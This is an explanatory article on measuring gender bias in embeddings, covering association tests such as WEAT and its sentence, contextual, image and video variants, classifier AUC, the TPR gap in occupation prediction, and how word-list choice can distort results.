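# Measuring gender bias in embeddings with association tests and classifier AUC

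## What the two measurements are and what they are meant to show

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a machine-learning model learns as a representation of a word, text, image, user or product. Items that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so software can compare meanings by arithmetic. These comparisons can also reveal social patterns in the training data, including associations between gender and occupation. Researchers look for such patterns in two main ways. Association tests compare how close chosen items lie to, say, male names and female names. Gender classifiers are models trained to predict a gender label from a vector, usually scored by accuracy or AUC ("area under the curve", a measure of ranking). People commonly call either result "gender bias", but the two methods measure different things, and neither directly measures how a product built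 on the embedding treats women and men.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model has assigned these vectors:

- she = (0.6, 0.8)
- he = (0.8, 0.6)
- nurse = (0, 1)
- engineer = (1, 0)

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

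The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. All four vectors above have length 1, so the cosine is the dot product. For "nurse" and "she" it is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and for "nurse" and "he" it is 0.6. For "engineer" the two values are swapped. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so doubling "nurse" to (0, 2) leaves every cosine unchanged. The two similarities of "nurse" differ by 0.2, and association tests average differences of this kind over whole sets of words.

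Search engines and recommenders use the same calculation. They convert a query and a catalogue of items into vectors and return the items most similar to the query. *Retail Product Search* (2026) describes such a system at the retailer Target, where it runs alongside ordinary keyword search, and lists others at Facebook, JD.com, Taobao and Walmart. According to *PAIR* (2026), which covers recommending people on LinkedIn, most large recommenders get their initial candidates from pairs of encoders, one for each side of the match. Some companies also embed their users. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes user vectors at Meta that many separate ranking models take as input.

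Discussions of gender mention hiring more often than any other application. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) explains the usual design, in which a model maps résumés and job postings into one space and similarity in that space drives the ranking. Any association with gender in the vectors is therefore an input to the ranking. It is less clear whether that association affects the final list, because other components often come afterwards. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a job and people search in which embeddings select the candidate results and a small language model then reorders the top 250.

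### The gender direction

Much of the work on gender in embeddings goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied a widely used set of word vectors. The word2vec algorithm had learned these vectors, with 300 numbers per word, from Google News articles. Subtracting such vectors can solve analogies. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In this set, it was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

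If subtraction captures a relationship, then "she" minus "he" should give a direction that stands for gender. Taking "he" minus "she" only flips the sign. In the toy example the difference is (−0.2, 0.2), or about (−0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to length 1. A word's projection onto this direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which is +0.71 for "nurse" and −0.71 for "engineer". Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this projection for occupation words in the Google News vectors. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out furthest toward "she", and maestro, skipper and protege furthest toward "he". Crowd workers in the United States separately rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings correlated with the projections at 0.51. The projections also correlated at 0.81 with those from a different algorithm trained on a different body of text, so the pattern was not specific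 to one model.

A single pair of words is a shaky basis for a direction. "Man" is also a verb, an exclamation and a word for humanity. The authors therefore took ten pairs, among them mother–father and Mary–John, and computed the principal component of the ten difference vectors, the one direction that accounts for the most variation among them. It explained far more than any other component did. Calling this direction *g*, they defined the direct bias of an embedding over a set *N* of words that ought to be gender-neutral:

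$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strictly to count small leanings. With *c* = 1 and 327 occupations, the result was 0.08. For comparison, two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. So the occupations do lean, but by less on average than the lists of extreme cases might suggest. Because the score uses absolute values, it would be the same if every stereotype were reversed.

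To apply the definition, someone has to decide which words belong in *N*, and no formula settles that. "Brother", for example, should be closer to "man" than to "woman", because gender is part of its meaning. For "nurse", the evidence of bias is that it is closer to "woman" than to "man". Its closeness to "woman" alone would not be evidence, since it is also fairly close to "man".

To show why gender bias in embeddings might matter, Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for a computer science PhD student over pages that differ only in the student's name. Computer science terms are closer to "John" than to "Mary" in the embedding, so a search engine using it could rank John's page higher. They did not test a working search engine.

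### Three questions behind one word

It is easy to infer a worse search rank from a vector that leans toward one gender without noticing the inference, partly because both are called "bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the word referred to many different system behaviours, often with no statement of who was harmed or how. For gender in embeddings, three questions need to be kept separate.

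Association tests measure whether some items are closer to one gender's items than to the other's. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. The items being tested don't need to have a gender themselves. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to podcast recommendation at Spotify, where a podcast's vector can be closer to those of male listeners or to those of female listeners.

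Gender classifiers test whether gender can be recovered from the vectors. They require items with a gender label, such as biographies or user accounts. How easily gender can be recovered is the embedding's extractability. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained classifiers on synthetic CVs whose biographies they had encoded with nine embedding models. Accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5% on the original biographies, and between 74.5% and 80.2% on versions without names, pronouns and titles. The accuracy on the original biographies is not very alarming, since an embedding that preserves the content of a text containing "she" will preserve that word's gender information too. The accuracy on the edited versions is more informative, because it shows that less obvious cues remain.

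To test whether a system built on the embeddings treats people differently by gender, researchers need the system, a task and a record of each gender's outcomes.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic measures, as most of the field does. Researchers compute intrinsic measures on the vectors, independently of any task, and extrinsic measures on a model's performance at a task. Association tests and gender classifiers are both intrinsic. Although a gender classifier makes predictions, researchers use it to inspect the vectors, which are rarely built for predicting gender.

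### Counting pairs: what AUC measures

A gender classifier normally gives each item a score, with a higher score meaning, for instance, "more likely a woman". AUC measures how well those scores put the two groups in order. Suppose three women's biographies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three men's score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every woman with every man gives nine pairs. The woman has the higher score in eight of them, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In general, with $n_F$ women and $n_M$ men,

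$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_F\,n_M}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in M}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

where $s$ is the score and a tie counts as half. This is the probability that a random woman scores above a random man. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what coin flips would achieve. The name comes from an equivalent definition, which Google's *Classification*, a tutorial page for developers, sets out: plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and take the area under the curve.

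Accuracy is the share of items that the classifier labels correctly at a chosen cut-off. The classifier above gets four of its six biographies right with a cut-off of 0.5, and five with a cut-off of 0.35. If all the scores were halved and the cut-off stayed at 0.5, the classifier would label everybody a man and its accuracy would be 50%. The AUC would still be 0.89, because the order of the scores would not change.

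AUC can also fall while accuracy stays the same. *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (2020) gives an example with 25 items, three of them positive. The classifier makes two mistakes in each version, so accuracy stays at 92%, but the AUC drops from 1.00 to just under 0.79 as two of the positive items fall below seven of the negative ones in the ranking.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of the groups. If 90 of 100 profiles belong to men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of the larger group. AUC can also mislead when the groups are very uneven. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that a large number of false positives can still be a low false positive rate when there are very many negatives. This is a serious problem for someone who will act on individual predictions,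 but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the vectors contain any information about gender.

### An extrinsic measure: occupation prediction

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the most familiar extrinsic test for gender. They collected 397,340 English-language biographies from a web crawl by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and the pronouns in each text supply a binary gender label. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography after removing the opening sentence that states it. They chose this task because automated recruiting depends on working out what people do.

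Their measure of unfairness is the TPR gap, where TPR is the true positive rate. For a given occupation, it is the share of women in that occupation whom the system correctly identifies, minus the same share for men. Rounded to 1,000 people of each gender, their result for surgeons works out like this:

- Women: 545 of 1,000 surgeons identified, a TPR of 54.5%.
- Men: 710 of 1,000 surgeons identified, a TPR of 71%, so the gap is −16.5 percentage points.

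Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those a classifier correctly identified from a record of which words appeared in each biography. A recruiter relying on this classifier would start from a pool more male than the profession. The classifier that used word embeddings also did worse on women relative to men in occupations with fewer women, with a correlation of 0.86. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles lowered that correlation to 0.71.

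Orgad and colleagues summarize the 28 gaps, one per occupation, in two ways. They sum the absolute gaps, which shows how differently the system performs for the two genders. They also correlate the gaps with the percentage of women in each occupation, which shows whether the differences follow existing imbalances. This correlation can be high even when every gap is tiny.

An extrinsic score measures the whole system, including the classifier and its training labels, so a large gap does not by itself show that the embedding is the cause. The presence of gender information also does not guarantee a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations where the gap was small or absent.

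Other extrinsic measures apply the same logic to a different outcome. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys rank applicants by scores free of gender bias, take the top 100, and calculate what share of the men and what share of the women in that group a model also places in its own top 100. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) simulates the selection of job candidates with text embedding models. The dataset a study uses does not determine which type of measure it reports. Yadav uses the Bias in Bios texts, which their creators collected for an extrinsic measure, to compute an intrinsic one, the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession.

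### Two kinds of harm

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm that a score might be evidence of. In the definitions Blodgett and colleagues use, allocational harm occurs when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Representational harm often contributes to allocational harm, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes, but it can also do damage on its own.

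Of the 146 papers in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. This mismatch was especially common in papers on embeddings, which often measured stereotyping but justified the work by its imagined effect on résumé filtering.

An association score is most directly relevant to representational harm. If software completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker" and shows the answer to a user, it has repeated a stereotype, even if no job is at stake. Beattie and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of harm in podcasts, where a recommender could reinforce stereotypes about what women and men listen to. The TPR gap for surgeons is relevant to allocation if somebody uses the classifier to find surgeons, because a surgeon whom the system misses may never hear about the post.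 A gender classifier's AUC is harder to link to either kind of harm. A vector that records that a biography is about a woman does not demean her, and it does not disadvantage her until some system acts on it. A high AUC does establish that the information is there for a later system to use.

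## Running an association test

The Word Embedding Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which psychologists ask people to sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. People sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which ideas are associated in the mind. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the embedding version in 2017, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. It replaces the person with an embedding and response time with cosine similarity. Later versions for sentences, images and video keep most of its formulas.

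### From four lists to an effect size

A test starts with four lists. The target sets *X* and *Y* contain the items being tested for gender association, and the attribute sets *A* and *B* represent the genders. In this example, which uses invented numbers, *X* is four career words, *Y* is four family words, *A* is four male names and *B* is four female names. *X* and *Y* should be the same size because the significance test moves words between them.

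The first calculation gives each target word an association score, its mean cosine similarity to *A* minus its mean cosine similarity to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose "executive" has cosines of 0.40, 0.29, 0.27 and 0.20 with the male names, and 0.28, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.08 with the female names. The means are 0.29 and 0.17, so the association score is 0.12. A positive score means that the word is closer to the male names. The other seven words go through the same calculation:

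| Career word | Score | Family word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| executive | 0.12 | relatives | 0.04 |
| business | 0.10 | home | −0.04 |
| salary | 0.08 | children | −0.06 |
| office | 0.02 | wedding | −0.10 |
| **Mean** | **0.08** | **Mean** | **−0.04** |

The difference of means is 0.12. Cosines have no natural unit, and a gap of 0.12 could be large in one embedding and trivial in another, so the last step divides it by the standard deviation of all eight scores together. The result is the WEAT effect size:

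$$d_W=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The eight scores have a mean of 0.02, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.0448. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.075, and a *d_W* of 1.60. Dividing by 7 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.08, and a *d_W* of 1.50. The published formula doesn't specify which to use, but *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original code used the sample version. NumPy defaults to the population version and pandas to the sample one, so a report should state which version it used. With eight words per set, the two values of *d_W* differ by only about 3%.

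Many papers call this number Cohen's *d* and apply its usual labels, under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The labels don't carry over, because Cohen's *d* divides by the spread within the groups, whereas the joint standard deviation also includes the gap between them. Because of this, *d_W* cannot exceed 2. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, mentions this limit in a footnote.

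The same lists and vectors can also produce different effect sizes, depending on which lists serve as targets. If the names became the targets and the career and family words the attributes, the raw difference would still be 0.12, because both arrangements combine the same four average cosines (career–male, career–female, family–male and family–female) with the same signs. The standard deviation would change, because it would measure the spread among names. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package that runs WEAT on language models, with a formula that standardizes over the gender words, whereas Caliskan and colleagues standardized over the math and arts words in their own test of math and arts.

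### The permutation test

A random division of eight words into two groups would also produce some difference of means. The permutation test measures how often a random division would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the career and family words.

There are 70 ways to split eight words into two groups of four. For each split, the test subtracts the second group's total score from the first group's. The real split gives 0.32 − (−0.16) = 0.48. Only one split gives a higher result. It exchanges "office" (0.02) for "relatives" (0.04), which gives 0.34 − (−0.18) = 0.52. Including the real split, 2 of the 70 splits score at least 0.48, so *p* = 2/70, or about 0.029.

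The formula in the WEAT paper counts only splits that score strictly higher than the real one, which would give 1/70, or 0.014. Counting ties is safer because the real split is one of the 70, and leaving it out gives a *p*-value of exactly zero whenever it is the most extreme. The test is also one-sided, checking only whether career words lean toward men. An equally strong lean the other way would give a *p*-value near 1, so the researcher has to fix the direction before seeing the scores.

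May and colleagues describe another difference between the formula and the original code, which drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and calculated the *p*-value from the curve's tail. In the eight-word example this would give about 0.017. May and colleagues found that their own data did not always follow a normal curve, so they used every split when there were 100,000 or fewer. Otherwise they sampled 99,999 and counted one more as a success, so that *p* could never fall below 0.00001. The change made little difference to one of the original results, the test of math and arts, which gave 0.018 with the normal curve and 0.016 with their method on the same word vectors.

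The size of the word lists limits how low *p* can be. With three words per set there are only 20 splits, so *p* cannot be lower than 0.05. With four per set the minimum is 0.014, and with eight it is about 0.00008. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) also uses a minimum of eight items, on the grounds that fewer do not represent a concept adequately.

A low *p*-value here means that dividing the words into career and family groups separates their gender association scores better than nearly all other ways of dividing them. In a psychology experiment the *p*-value reflects variation among people, but the "subjects" in WEAT are words, as Caliskan and colleagues stress. The test therefore doesn't measure how much individual writers differ, or how much the vectors would change if someone retrained the model.

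### The original gender tests

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests, three of them about gender, on GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took every word list from earlier psychological studies, so they could not have picked words to suit the result. They then repeated the tests on the word2vec vectors from Google News that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

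| Target sets | Attribute sets | *d_W*, GloVe | *p* | *d_W*, word2vec | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male vs female names | Career vs family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 | 0.0001 |
| Math vs arts | Male vs female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.027 |
| Science vs arts | Male vs female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.01 |

Each set has eight words, given here in alphabetical order:

- **Names:** Bill, Greg, Jeff, John, Kevin, Mike, Paul, Steve; and Amy, Ann, Diana, Donna, Joan, Kate, Lisa, Sarah.
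- **Career and family:** business, career, corporation, executive, management, office, professional, salary; and children, cousins, family, home, marriage, parents, relatives, wedding.
- **Math and arts:** addition, algebra, calculus, computation, equations, geometry, math, numbers; and art, dance, drama, literature, novel, poetry, sculpture, symphony.
- **Male and female terms (math test):** boy, brother, he, him, his, male, man, son; and daughter, female, girl, her, hers, she, sister, woman.
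- **Science:** astronomy, chemistry, Einstein, experiment, NASA, physics, science, technology. The arts list for this test has "Shakespeare" instead of "sculpture", and words such as "uncle" and "aunt" replace "man", "woman" and four other gender terms.

All three results match the stereotype in both embeddings, so they don't depend on one algorithm or one body of text. The results aren't fully independent, though, because the math and science tests share seven of their eight arts words and five of the eight words for each gender. The science list also includes "Einstein", which might be close to male terms because Einstein was a man.

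On the career and family test, GloVe had an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 for the about 39,000 people who took the IAT. This difference doesn't show that GloVe is more biased than the participants, because 1.81 is relative to the spread among names and 0.72 is relative to the spread among people.

Tests unrelated to gender are useful as checks. Flowers against insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, gave an effect size of 1.50 on GloVe. If an embedding fails this test, WEAT probably doesn't work well on it, and a low gender score would be very weak evidence that the embedding has little gender bias.

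### One target at a time, and the labour statistics

*d_W* compares two target sets, so it can be high even when both are closer to the same attribute set. If every association score in the eight-word example rose by 0.10, *d_W* and *p* would not change, but the family words would average 0.06 and be closer to the male names too. Wolfe and colleagues found this in one of the original tests. Young people's names scored as more pleasant than old people's names, with an effect size of 1.21, yet both sets were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

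The one-target version, SC-WEAT (for "single category"), avoids this by scoring one word against the two attribute sets:

$$\text{SC-WEAT}(w)=\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\text{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The numerator is again the association score, but the denominator is now the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the names. For "executive" in the example, the eight cosines have a sample standard deviation of 0.10, so the result is 0.12/0.10 = 1.20. Because there is no second target set to swap words with, a permutation test can shuffle the names between *A* and *B* instead.

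SC-WEAT suits questions about particular occupations, and Caliskan and colleagues first used it for that. They scored each of 50 occupation words against the male and female terms and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The correlation was 0.90. Most official job titles have several words, but GloVe had vectors only for single words, so they shortened titles where they could ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") and dropped the rest. They also scored 50 names used by both women and men and compared those scores with 1990 census data, which gave a correlation of 0.84.

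The 0.90 correlation with employment statistics is good evidence that association scores measure something real. Nobody gave GloVe any employment figures, yet the scores follow them closely, which they could not do if differences between cosines were mostly noise. This validates the vectors as a reflection of society, but it doesn't show that the scores predict harm. Correlation ignores scale, so if every occupation's score were a tenth as large, the correlation would still be 0.90, although the effect on a search ranking might be much smaller. The close match also makes it harder to call the scores a distortion, since "nurse" could lean toward women because most nurses are women.

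Caliskan and colleagues also tested one working system, Google Translate. They gave it two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun, and it returned a stereotyped translation that a user would see: "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." They did not measure the vectors inside the translator, so the example doesn't connect an association score to a system's behaviour.

### Sentences and words in context

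GloVe and word2vec store one fixed vector for each word. Later language models compute a word's vector from the text around it, so "office" has a different vector in every sentence. Many of these models also produce a single vector for a whole text. The cosine formulas still work, but the researcher has to choose which vectors to put in the sets.

May and colleagues extended WEAT to sentence vectors with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT inserts each word from the original lists into templates such as "This is Katie" or "Katie is here", which are meant to add as little meaning as possible. When May and colleagues averaged GloVe vectors over each sentence, the test of names with career and family words gave an effect size of 1.74, close to the 1.81 for single words. BERT, a language model from 2018, gave only 0.08 with sentences and 0.21 with single words.

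That result doesn't show that BERT is unbiased, because with single words it also scored only 0.22 on flowers and insects. BERT's results on related tests were inconsistent too. With sentences, the *p*-value was 0.00001 for math and arts but 0.14 for science and arts, even though the two tests share most of their words. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. They suspected that the templates carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these models.

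Templates also make it easier to get a significant result. The name templates turn each name into eight sentences, so eight names become 64 items, and the permutation test treats all 64 as independent. This may explain why the averaged GloVe vectors showed a smaller effect with sentences than with words, yet only the sentence result remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Shuffling whole names, keeping each name's sentences together, would be a fairer test.

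Sentences allow tests that single words cannot express. May and colleagues compared "John is an engineer" and similar sentences about men with the same sentences about women, using statements such as "The engineer is competent" and "The engineer is incompetent" as attributes. BERT had an effect size of 1.17 in the expected direction, but no model's result on the engineer sentences remained significant after the correction. Only the versions with plain templates, which don't mention a job, produced results that did, with some models associating women with incompetence.

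Another option is to keep the templates but take the vector of the word itself, so that the rest of the sentence has less influence. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* proposed this in the same year.

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) uses a model's word predictions instead of cosines. It compares how likely the model is to fill the blank in a sentence such as "___ likes math" with "he" or "she". This works only for models that predict missing words, and it measures bias in their predictions, not their embeddings.

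Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with sentences that people had actually written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, runs as follows:

1. Collect real sentences that contain each word on the lists. They used Reddit comments from 2014.
2. Compute the word's vector in each sentence.
3. Pick one vector at random for every word and calculate the WEAT effect size.
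4. Repeat this 10,000 times and combine the results into a weighted average.

The sampling is necessary because the combinations multiply so quickly. Twenty words with just two sentences each already allow more than a million different tests. For the average, Guo and Caliskan used a random-effects model, a method for combining medical or psychological studies whose true effects may differ:

$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

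Here *d_i* is the effect size in draw *i*, *V_i* is the variance of the association scores within that draw, and the last term is the variance between draws. The combined effect sizes for the three gender tests were:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career vs family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Math vs arts | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Science vs arts | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

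The main benefit is the distribution behind each average, which shows how much the association depends on context. Guo and Caliskan found that the template-based results in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) were single points within such distributions. The scores still depend on the choice of sentences. When Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for all four models, BERT's score for career and family fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and its score for science and arts changed sign, from −0.07 to 0.17.

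CEAT's *p*-values are of little use. Almost all the *p*-values for the gender tests were below 10⁻³⁰, even for an effect size of −0.07, because the standard error shrinks as the researcher draws more samples from the same words and model. With 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, GPT-2's result for math and arts was no longer significant, though no effect size in the study changed by as much as 0.1.

### Images, speech and video

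Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the test to images and replicated eight biases known from psychology. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) comprises 15 tests and about 200 images. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the image sources as the IAT itself, the standard research dataset CIFAR-100, and Google Image Search. The calculation is the same as for words. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) applied iEAT to a range of image models, using up to 10,000 random splits and counting ties.

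Images raise two problems that word lists don't. An image model computes a vector at each layer of the network, and the researcher has to choose which layer to use. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) calls this choice crucial and notes that the right layer depends on the model and how its developers trained it. Pictures also show more than the concept they stand for. The word "salary" has no visible gender, but a photograph meant to represent a career may well show a man in a suit, so we would expect it to be similar to other pictures of men.

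Slaughter and colleagues introduced SpEAT in 2023. Wolfe and colleagues describe it as an association test for pretrained speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper.

The newest version of the test is for video. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) applied it to sets of 30 five-second clips from OpenAI's Sora. They took a frame every quarter of a second, converted the 20 frames to vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space, and averaged them into one vector per video. Videos of women were closer than videos of men to videos of pleasant things, with an effect size of 1.07. The researchers also scored 17 occupations with a one-target version, SC-VEAT, and the scores correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of men in each occupation.

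The other tests measure bias in the embeddings themselves, as when WEAT is applied to GloVe, but VEAT uses CLIP's embeddings to measure bias in Sora. Any gender association in CLIP could therefore affect the result. Sun and colleagues checked for this by asking people to judge the videos, and their judgments agreed with VEAT on the direction of the association wherever the bias was significant. Every occupation video showed a face on a grey background, so unlike a score for word vectors, SC-VEAT probably comes close to measuring something users see, which is how often Sora's engineers and housekeepers look like men.

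### Matching the test to the embedding

For fixed word vectors, the original WEAT is the natural choice, with SC-WEAT added to show which way each target leans.

CEAT is the most informative option for a language model that gives access to the vector of each word in a text. Averaging each word's vectors over several sentences and running ordinary WEAT on the averages takes less computation. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) did this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, with up to 20 sentences per word. Averaging gives one clear effect size but hides the variation between contexts. Neither method is possible when a company doesn't release the vectors, which is why Guo and Caliskan could not test GPT-3.

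Search and hiring systems usually store one vector per document, so they need a sentence-level test. Template sentences such as "This is Katie" are a weak point, because a system that compares résumés with job postings will rarely process a text that short. It makes more sense to use real job postings as targets and pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and pronouns as attributes. Each pair then holds qualifications constant, and the test computes association scores from the same cosines that the system uses for ranking.

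Embeddings of users and products often include no words for the lists. The attribute sets can then be the vectors of male and female users, as in the podcast study at Spotify. With thousands of users in each set, the averages will be stable, but they will reflect every difference between those men and women, including age and country. Matching the two groups on such characteristics before running the test makes it more plausible that the result reflects gender.

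## How association tests go wrong

A WEAT score can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. The problem may come from the choice of words, their frequency in the training text, their small number, the averaging, or the geometry of the embedding. Researchers have proposed remedies for all of these, but most of the remedies also have weaknesses.

### Choosing the words

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that the choice of word lists can determine the result. They ran WEAT with one word in each set, using "door" and "curtain" as the targets. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both tests gave an effect size of 2.0, the maximum, and a *p*-value of zero.

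Neither the effect size nor the *p*-value is informative when each target set has only one word. The effect size is the gap between the two association scores divided by their population standard deviation, and with only two scores that ratio is always 2.0. It was 2.0 for "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", even though the gap was only 0.001. The *p*-value is zero only because the original formula ignores ties. Counting ties would make it 0.5, since two words allow only two splits.

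The effect size depends on which words are in the lists. In the eight-word example of career and family words, *d_W* was 1.50 with the sample standard deviation. The 16 ways to drop one career word and one family word give effect sizes from 1.33 (without "executive" and "children") to 1.77 (without "office" and "relatives"). A researcher who wanted a larger effect could easily defend dropping "office" and "relatives", which are not the clearest examples of their categories. Real tests use longer lists, so each word has less influence, but the choice of words still affects the result.

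WEAT's results also depend on which words stand for gender. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 occupations in the Google News vectors with ten gender pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and recorded whether each pair put an occupation on the male or the female side. Agreement between the pairs, measured by kappa, was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. About a quarter of the occupations fell on the same side with all ten pairs. Plurals and capital letters also changed the results. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female, and gal–guy hardly agreed with Gal–Guy (kappa 0.03).

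Some of this disagreement must come from occupations with scores near zero, where a tiny change reverses the direction. But changing the pair also moved the score by more than one standard deviation, measured over about 48,000 common words, in 69% of cases, so near-zero scores can't explain all of it. WEAT normally averages over eight or so words per gender, which should cancel part of the noise, so the result is most damaging to methods that rely on a single pair.

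Zhang and colleagues also dispute the best-known example of gender bias in embeddings, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". They attribute it to the high similarity between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Adding the small difference between them to "computer programmer" hardly moves it, and the usual search excludes the three input words, so it has to return something else nearby. This objection to the analogy doesn't explain why the projections of occupations onto the gender direction correlated with people's ratings of stereotypes.

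Taking word lists from earlier research, as Caliskan and colleagues did, prevents a researcher from choosing words to suit the result, but the words may not suit a new purpose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) traced where bias studies get their word lists and tested the lists on three collections of English text. They found that researchers often reuse lists made for another context, and that the words' social biases and linguistic features can affect the measurement. For example, names like Greg and Donna also suggest an American of a certain age, so a test that uses them doesn't measure gender alone.

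Researchers can check whether a result depends on the choice of words by repeating the test with several reasonable word lists and reporting the range of results. If the sign changes between lists, the test has not found a stable association. A narrow range is more reassuring, although the result may not hold for words that none of the lists include.

### RIPA, an alternative to WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It starts from a gender direction *b* of length 1, which the researcher finds as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, by taking the first principal component of the differences between paired words such as "man" and "woman". The score of a word *w* is then a dot product:

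$$\text{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot b$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled every word vector to length 1 before projecting it, whereas RIPA keeps the original lengths. In the toy embedding, "nurse" is (0, 1) and its RIPA score toward "she" is 0.71. Lengthening the vector to (0, 2) would raise the score to 1.41 without changing any cosine.

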